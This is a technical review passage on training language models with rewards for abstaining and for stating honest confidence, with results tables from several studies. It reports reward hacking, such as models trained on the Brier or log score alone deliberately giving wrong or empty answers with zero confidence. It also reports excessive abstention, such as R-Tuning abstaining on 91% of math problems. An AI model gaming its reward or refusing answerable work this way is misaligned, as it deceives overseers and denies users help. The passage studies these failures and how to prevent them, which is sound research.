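For every hundred questions, the three-outcome Llama model gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong answers than the two-outcome model. Its abstentions were clearly selective, since random abstention would have removed the same share of right and wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping −1 for errors. In this test Llama could consult documents.

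| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same score that a reward of 0 trains for. If each error subtracts 3 points instead, the model that earned 0.5 for abstaining scores +3, the middle one −2 and the first −23. The best reward therefore depends on how much errors matter where the model is used.

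Mohamadi and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately with each penalty on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
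| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty L from 0 to 1 nearly halves the errors and lowers accuracy by less than one point. A little of the drop in errors comes from formatting, since answers in an invalid format made up about 1.6 points of the errors at L = 0 and 0.2 at L = 1. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes about 2.5 points of errors and 19 points of right answers, so the answers the model gave up would have been right about 88% of the time. That is below the 91% threshold for answering, so abstaining was the correct response to the penalty.

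A model trained with a given penalty doesn't always score best under that penalty. When scoring deducts 5 points per error, the model trained with L = 1 averages 0.56 points per question, slightly more than the one trained with L = 5.

### When a model abstains on everything

A large penalty can teach a model to stop answering altogether. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty it got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1 it got only 2% or 3% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, they report, it abstained on everything. (A caption in their appendix describes this run more mildly, as answering less often, so the collapse may not have been complete.)

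This could happen if, early in training, the model is right 70% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong. With a penalty of 20, answering earns 0.7 − 20 × 0.3 = −5.3 on average, so the model does much better by abstaining on every puzzle. Once it does so, every response in a group earns 0, every advantage is zero, and the model can't learn that some puzzles are safe to answer.

The run with a penalty of 10 came close to this trap. Around step 80 the model was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen back to about 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. At 97% abstention, about one in five groups of eight responses would still contain an attempt if attempts were spread evenly. Successful attempts earned more than abstentions, so these occasional attempts were apparently enough for the model to recover.

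Other training methods can also produce excessive abstention. R-Tuning, one of Wei and colleagues' comparison methods, trains a model to imitate the response "I don't know" on questions it never answered correctly in 256 tries. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of grade-school mathematics problems and got 2% right, down from 83% before training. The three-outcome model abstained on 3% and got 85% right.

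A developer might prefer one model that adapts to whatever penalty the user states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model for this purpose by putting a randomly chosen penalty in each prompt. From the lowest stated penalty to the highest, its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

Off-the-shelf models responded even less. The researchers gave eleven of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, questions with penalties of up to 100 points per error and asked them to maximize their expected score. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, whatever the penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. On harder science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. These models are all old now, and newer ones seem to respond more,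 since Kalai and colleagues found in early 2026 that models generally abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose.

### Pass marks and risky methods

Guessing is only one kind of risk. Many tasks have results that range from poor to excellent, but a pass-or-fail reward reduces each result to a success or a failure by setting a pass mark. For example, a program that passes eight of ten tests may earn no reward.

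Suppose the pass mark is 90 out of 100. A safe method always scores 80, while a risky one scores 95 on three tries in ten and 40 on the rest.

| Method | Average score | Average reward, pass mark 90 | Average reward, pass mark 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky | 56.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a pass mark of 90, the risky method gets more reward than the safe one, even though its average score is much lower. If a group of 16 attempts contains ten safe ones and six risky ones, and only two of the risky ones pass, GRPO gives each safe attempt an advantage of −0.38 and the risky attempts an average of +0.63, so the model learns to use the risky method. With a pass mark of 75, it learns to use the safe one.

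A pass mark favours whatever makes a pass most likely, which isn't always the riskier method. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and the pass mark is 90, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 20 raises the chance of passing from 2% to 31%. If the average is 95, the same change lowers the chance from 84% to 60%. Risky methods therefore help when a typical result would fail. Forecasting contests with a single prize encourage bold forecasts for much the same reason.

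We can use this reasoning to predict which method a model will learn for a given task, but not whether a preference for risk would carry over to other decisions. There is little direct evidence on that.

### Measured attitudes to risk

Researchers have mostly measured models' attitudes to risk with lotteries. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100, and compared their choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation with this agent was between 0.86 and 1 for three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for the chat models, and 0.14 for 360 people. Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human departures from the average-payoff rule, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to other choices.

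Pairs of open models from the same family followed the same pattern. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like other chat models, and the math-trained version behaved like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. Such training often includes pass-or-fail rewards, but it also teaches the arithmetic needed to work out which gamble has the higher average payoff. Another of their results suggests that calculation matters. When they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, every leading model moved away from the average-payoff rule, and the chat models moved furthest.

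Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. The *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that a model values as much as the gamble. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, which indicates caution, while GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. The researchers treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality even though the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, probably because the guaranteed amounts were whole numbers and a model that gambles when offered 9 but accepts 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

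Newer models were mostly closer to risk neutrality, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Greater capability therefore doesn't determine a model's attitude to risk. All the gambles in this test had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

A model may not have a single attitude to risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' answers to a survey on risky activities and their choices in lotteries. Claude Opus 5's responses showed a fair willingness to go whitewater rafting but caution with money. Developers can also change these attitudes deliberately. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) did this by training models on multiple-choice questions about financial and business risks.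 It describes the effect of ordinary post-training on risk preferences as underexplored.

None of these studies measures the same model before and after pass-or-fail training with everything else fixed, so they can't show how the reward changes risk attitudes, but they do help explain why models guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost like risk-neutral agents in the lotteries of Ge and colleagues, yet they kept answering medical questions when Mohamadi and colleagues told them they would lose 100 points for an error. The lotteries gave them the probabilities, but on the medical questions they had to estimate their own chance of being right. A risk-neutral model that is almost certain of every answer will keep answering despite even a very large penalty, so misjudged confidence is a better explanation than a taste for risk, as it was for bettors at the racetrack.

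Some failures don't fit that explanation. On one ambiguous word problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3's reasoning mentioned the risk and gave "I don't know" as the safest response, but the model then answered 99076.92, which was wrong.

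## Rewards that pay for correctness and honest confidence together

A pass-or-fail reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so an obvious way to reduce overconfidence is to score that confidence too. But the Brier score fails as the only reward, because the model also chooses its answers. It can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

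Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the Brier score alone and with the log score alone. Accuracy ended below 0.1% on all four of their datasets. Damani and colleagues got the same result from a model that pass-or-fail training had already made accurate. After further training on the Brier score alone, it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00, and its accuracy was 0%.

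### Adding correctness to the Brier score

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, pays for correctness as well. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = a − (q − a)²

At full confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, and at 0, both are 0.

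For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, and an honest model then earns p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.6 chance earns 0.36 on average, one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0. (The reward is exactly twice the profit from a bet at a random price.)

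The balance between the two terms matters. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to stress honesty, an honest model earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is below one half. The table shows what an honest model earns on average under four rewards. The last adds the log score to correctness.

| Chance of being right | Pass-or-fail | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
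|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0 under all four rewards. A model therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving up in this way when its chance of success is below 0.5 with the doubled penalty, or below about 0.65 with the log score.

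### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of HotpotQA from which they removed two source paragraphs at random, so that some questions lacked evidence needed to answer them.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
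| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. It lost more with the log score at every difficulty level, as expected from that score's higher threshold. Some of the trained models learned to write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory fits other datasets less well. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both of these rewards drove accuracy to zero even on the easy problems, about half of which the model could otherwise solve. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled penalty barely lowered accuracy, although the model solved only a third of the hard problems. We can therefore work out from the payoff when giving up earns more reward, but not whether the model will learn to give up during training, or whether it will still attempt the questions it can answer.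 A total collapse is probably hard to reverse, for the same reason as in training with large penalties for errors.

Damani and colleagues had produced the collapse only in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could give an invalid answer. With the log score, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. With RLCR, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, they saw no gaming with the log score, and accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR. However, their model was larger than Tan and colleagues' model, and they measured this accuracy on questions with all the evidence present, where the incentive to give up is weakest.

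When the evidence for a question is missing, many users would prefer "unknown" to a guess labelled "20% sure". Tan and colleagues leave open which of the two a developer should encourage. But a developer who wants abstentions can reward them explicitly and choose the threshold, whereas a doubled Brier penalty makes the model abstain when its confidence is below one half, whether or not anyone intended it.

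### Which rewards are safe from gaming

Write f(c) for the reward of a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) for the reward of a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call a reward *non-hackable* if it has three properties:

- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Honest confidence earns the most on average.
- The average reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

The last property rules out gaming, and there is a simple way to check it. An honest model earns H(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Because a small misreport makes almost no difference near the honest report, the slope of H is just

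H′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

A right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. As confidence increases, the reward for a right answer, f, rises and the reward for a wrong one, g, falls. The gap between them is therefore smallest at a confidence of 0, so we only need to check it there. Under RLCR the gap is 2c, which is never negative. With the doubled penalty it is 4c − 1, so below a confidence of 0.25 a right answer earns less than a wrong one.

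Tan and colleagues prove that a reward has these properties, in a weak form that allows flat stretches, exactly when

f′(c) = (1 − c) m(c) and g′(c) = −c m(c)

for some weight m(c) that is never negative, and f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. The weight m is the same one that turns a mixture of bets into a proper scoring rule. It is 2 everywhere for RLCR and 0 everywhere for a pass-or-fail reward, which therefore satisfies only the weak form.

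This refines the claim in Damani and colleagues' abstract that any bounded proper scoring rule would work in place of the Brier score, since the doubled Brier penalty is bounded and proper but fails. Their appendix gives the missing condition, that the reward for correctness must outweigh the penalty. A log score can meet this condition if the model's confidence can't get too close to 0. Tan and colleagues scaled down the log term so that the condition held for any confidence above 1/203, and they found no sign of gaming.

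They also connect these rewards to exam-style penalties, where a confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Suppose a model's stated confidence decides whether it answers at each threshold. With a confidence of 0.7, it answers at every threshold below 0.7 and abstains at the rest. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the total reward is

Right: f(c) = ∫₀^c w(t) dt

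Wrong: g(c) = −∫₀^c w(t) t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for right answers and −c² for wrong ones, which is RLCR. Every non-hackable reward is an average of this kind plus a constant that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. RLCR therefore tests the model at all thresholds at once, whereas a reward with one fixed penalty tests it at one. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of half a point for abstaining. When they later asked it to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31.

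A reward that can't be gamed can still train a model poorly. One of the non-hackable rewards that Tan and colleagues tried, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. They describe accuracy under their non-hackable rewards as largely similar to accuracy under pass-or-fail training, which is fair for the others but not for the hybrid. One possible reason for the drop is that, at low confidence, the hybrid's extra reward for a right answer is only about half of RLCR's.

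### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained RLCR models on the same questions as their pass-or-fail models. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, a written analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The arrows in the table go from the pass-or-fail model to the RLCR model.

| Model and training | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
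| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other tasks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other tasks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
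| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain the improvement in ECE. On HotpotQA, the main model's confidence scores covered the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, so it wasn't simply reporting its average accuracy every time. The pass-or-fail model's scores were almost all above 0.9.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tasks, where an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. The model's confidence scores were also inconsistent on these tasks. Scores for incompatible answers to the same question should add up to no more than 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar tasks, although by less than the pass-or-fail model's sums did.

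A developer could leave the pass-or-fail model unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. On HotpotQA, this gave an ECE of 0.07, nearly as good as RLCR. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. But RLCR needs only one model, and in the HotpotQA runs it carried over better to other tasks.

To see how much the written analysis contributes, the researchers told the RLCR model to skip it and the pass-or-fail model to write one.

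| Model | Tokens per answer, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Pass-or-fail with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Pass-or-fail without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward matters far more than the analysis. But the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training, so the second row doesn't show how well a model would do without that practice.

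On mathematics the analyses were mostly generic, so Damani and colleagues tried a warm-up. Before reinforcement training, they trained the model to imitate analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 of the model's own solutions. The final model had a better ECE on mathematics, 0.08, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, seven points below RLCR without the warm-up. Accuracy fell because the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a habit from its mathematics training. Adding an instruction not to put numbers there for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

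### Does honesty cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy with RLCR. They trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 60.4% with ordinary GRPO and 56.5% with RLCR. On the 2024 AIME contest, when both models stated a confidence, GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, GRPO scored 32.0% and RLCR 26.7%.

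Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives each part of the response its own reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens after it get an advantage based on

−|confidence − target|

where the target is a mixture of the group's accuracy and whether this particular answer was right. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, because a single result is always 0 or 1, while the individual result teaches the model to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

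DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for the GRPO model's stated confidence. When the researchers merged the two rewards again but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Removing the individual results from the target raised ECE to 0.209, and removing the group's accuracy from the target lowered the model's accuracy to 58.7%.

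DCPO's use of the absolute gap between stated confidence and its target is questionable, because this linear score encourages exaggeration. Tan and colleagues note that the reward isn't proper. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right and the model can't tell which. The targets are 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the model does best by always stating 0.85, the more common target. Squaring the gap would fix this, because the model would then do best by stating the average target, 0.70. Ma and colleagues' optimality theorem for their method assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

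Several studies have measured accuracy under these rewards. The percentages in the table are comparable only within a row because the test sets differ.

| Study | Model | Training problems | Pass-or-fail | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | DeepMath (hard part) | 41.9% | 39.8% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
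| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepCoder (programming) | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |

Three of the studies used the same model and the same training problems, yet RLCR lowered scores by 3.9 points in one, lowered them by 2.4 in another and raised them by 1.2 in the third. The choice of model or subject therefore can't explain the disagreement. More likely causes are the details of the training algorithm, the selection of test problems, and chance. Fan and colleagues averaged three training runs, and their standard errors were about one point, so a loss of 2.4 points is suggestive but not conclusive.

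The largest loss also depends on the choice of baseline. The 60.4% is the accuracy of a GRPO model that Ma and colleagues didn't ask for a confidence. When they did ask, its accuracy dropped to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR's. Against that lower baseline, RLCR was ahead on three of the five benchmarks and behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, which have 30 problems each. The higher baseline is the right one for a developer who would otherwise ship a model that states no confidence, but comparing RLCR with it mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of asking for a confidence.

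RLCR might be expected to lose some accuracy on hard problems because the gap between its rewards for right and wrong answers is 2c, where c is the model's stated confidence. A model that honestly states a confidence of 0.1 gets only 0.2 more for being right, compared with 1 more under a pass-or-fail reward. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to an honest model's average reward under RLCR and 0.05 under pass-or-fail. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation in each group offsets part of this difference. The weaker incentive is consistent with the losses on the AIME contests and the two-point loss that Tan and colleagues found on DeepMath. DCPO avoids this problem because its answer tokens keep the full reward for correctness.

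RLCR seems to lower accuracy by zero to about four points, and the larger drops come from difficult problems. DCPO has done better on accuracy, but it isn't reliably better calibrated. On mathematics, Fan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.217 for DCPO and 0.159 for RLCR, whereas Ma and colleagues found a lower ECE for DCPO.

### When a model keeps writing the same few numbers

RLCR left Qwen3-8B with an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, far above the 0.03 it achieved with Qwen2.5-7B. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* attributes this to Qwen3-8B almost always stating high confidence before this training begins, since reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes.

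The researchers show that the average push on each number is

(probability of writing it) × (its average score − the model's average score)

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.3. If it writes 0.3 once in a thousand responses, the push towards that honest report is about 0.0004. If it does so in a fifth of its responses, the push is about 0.07, or 160 times as strong. A model that starts out nearly always stating high confidence will therefore be slow to learn to state low confidence, even when doing so earns a higher reward.

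During one RLCR run, expected calibration error (ECE) fell but AUROC didn't improve, because the model mostly shifted among a few confidence values it used often. Accuracy on MinervaMath, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, was 39.1% lower than on the easier MATH-500, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed warm-up, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each training question and replaces the confidence in each with a target, which is the average of the success rate on that question and the correctness of that response. It then selects equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that the model practises writing low confidences as often as high ones. The model learns the confidence from all of these responses but the reasoning only from correct ones.

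| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 |

The warm-up also lowered ECE for the three other confidence-training methods tested, and for RLCR on a small Gemma model. Unlike the warm-up Damani and colleagues used, it didn't hurt accuracy on other subjects. It isn't a substitute for reinforcement training, because CalibSFT alone had an AUROC of 0.61 on other subjects, worse than the untrained model's 0.66.

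### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues think the problem is having the model write its confidence as a number at all. Suppose a model should state 0.7 for an answer but writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half. Its average is right, but each report is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared error. Training can remove that extra error by making the model write the same number every time. A written number also gives the training algorithm little information, since the reward for writing "0.9" doesn't show whether 0.85 would have been better.

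Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, for confidence. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, the software reads the probabilities of both tokens and calculates

confidence = P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)]

This number varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the developer can minimize its squared error directly rather than through a reward. The target is the same mixture of group and individual results that DCPO uses. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, such as a confident error or an unexpected success.

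In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. Without the extra weighting, accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's, so the accuracy gain comes from the weighting rather than the new confidence readout. The readout is more clearly useful for keeping only answers above a chosen confidence level. On mathematics, RLCR offered 15 usable cut-offs, while CREDO offered 372. In the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's.

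A further test suggests how much information is lost in sampling. For the models that write a number, the researchers averaged over all the digits the model might have written, without retraining. This raised the pass-or-fail model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 but barely changed its ECE, which went from 0.199 to 0.192. The model was therefore much better at ranking its answers than its written numbers suggested, but about as overconfident as before.

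### Rewarding agreement between answers

Another approach does not ask the model to state its confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that an RLCR-trained Llama model gave different confidence scores to responses with the same meaning. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they group sampled responses by meaning, but they base confidence on how concentrated the responses are across all the groups, not just on the size of the largest. Confidence is 1 if all the responses agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings.

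Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) adds a second term to the pass-or-fail reward. A right response gets the share of the other responses that agree with it, while a wrong response gets the share that disagree. For example, if four of eight responses are right, three repeat the same error and one makes a different error, the second term is 3/7 for each right response, 5/7 for each repeated error and 1 for the unique error. On its own, this term would favour the errors in this group, especially the unique one. The pass-or-fail reward adds 1 to each right response, which raises its total to 10/7, above that of any error.

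Yu and colleagues raise the weight on the second reward during training until it exceeds the weight on correctness. This again lets a model game the reward on hard questions. If only one response in a group is right, no other response agrees with it and it receives a reward of 1, while a unique error receives slightly more than 1. Accuracy on HotpotQA was indeed 1 to 4 points lower than with the pass-or-fail reward for their three models.

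The table gives the average ECE over four sets of factual questions, including HotpotQA, the training task. The RLCR figures use stated confidence, and the others use agreement.

| Model | Before training | Pass-or-fail | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

CSR has the lowest error throughout, although it needs several responses to produce a confidence and RLCR needs one.

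The first two columns may matter more, because they directly test whether pass-or-fail training makes a model's samples agree too much, by comparing agreement with accuracy before and after training. Calibration hardly changed. For Llama, ECE improved from 0.295 to 0.257 on HotpotQA and got worse by between 0.01 and 0.05 on each of the other three sets. The collapse onto one answer that theory predicts evidently didn't get far in these runs. The runs may have been too short, since the Qwen model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by only two points. None of the three models was well calibrated before training, so the test also can't show how such training affects a well-calibrated model.

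### Matching stated confidence to the model's own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim instead for *faithful calibration*, where a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gives an answer in 6 of 10 samples, it should state a confidence of about 0.6.

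Their reward combines this match with correctness, ordinary calibration and format. In addition, the model predicts how faithful its own confidence scores are. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the algorithm multiplies that part of its advantage by

2 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

so the model learns most from faithful responses whose faithfulness it also judged correctly. This is the "metacognitive feedback" of the title.

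The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets, using a faithfulness score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
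| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

With the feedback, faithfulness improved for both models. It improved most for Qwen3-8B, which had shown no improvement from the same rewards alone. With special prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. The last column compares the models' agreement with their accuracy. With the feedback, this measure improved for Qwen3-8B but got worse for Llama.

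Faithful confidence also shares a weakness with agreement between samples, because an error that the model repeats in every sample gets a confidence of 100%.

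## Training forecasters on events that resolve yes or no

Forecasting is the clearest test of how a reward affects the uncertainty a model expresses. A model that is only 50% sure of its answer to a math problem could often become surer by reasoning better, because the problem already has an answer. But nobody can work out today whether a close vote next month will pass, so the best forecast is usually somewhere between 0 and 1, even though the vote will either pass or fail. If training pushes such forecasts to 0 or 1, that certainty can't have come from better reasoning.

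### A yes-or-no outcome with two different rewards

Suppose the evidence supports a 0.7 chance that an event will happen. A forecast of 0.7 never matches the outcome, which is either 1 or 0, but it has the lowest average Brier penalty of any forecast, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 if the forecast is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both get an average reward of 0.7, the same as the honest forecast of 0.7, so the model has no incentive to be honest. The problem is worse if the model only answers "yes" or "no" and the developer reads its forecast from the share of "yes" answers. The model then gets the highest average reward by always answering "yes", as it did by always answering A in the earlier example with two answers. The harm comes from rewarding the model only for picking the right side,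 since yes-or-no outcomes do no harm under a proper scoring rule.

### Ten thousand questions from Polymarket

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was minus the Brier penalty, or −1 if the output contained no valid probability. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because on a second pass it would have learned the outcomes themselves.

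The researchers tried standard GRPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and also doesn't divide. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On the question of whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at "almost zero" and its forecast was 0.000. After GRPO without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Extreme forecasts can be right, but the pattern fits Bereket and Leskovec's finding that the division rewards exaggeration.

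The group's previous method probably had a similar flaw. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) ranked a model's own forecasts by how close they were to the outcome, then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Like GRPO's division, this ranking ignores how much better one forecast is than another, so it favours bold forecasts that are usually slightly better but occasionally much worse.

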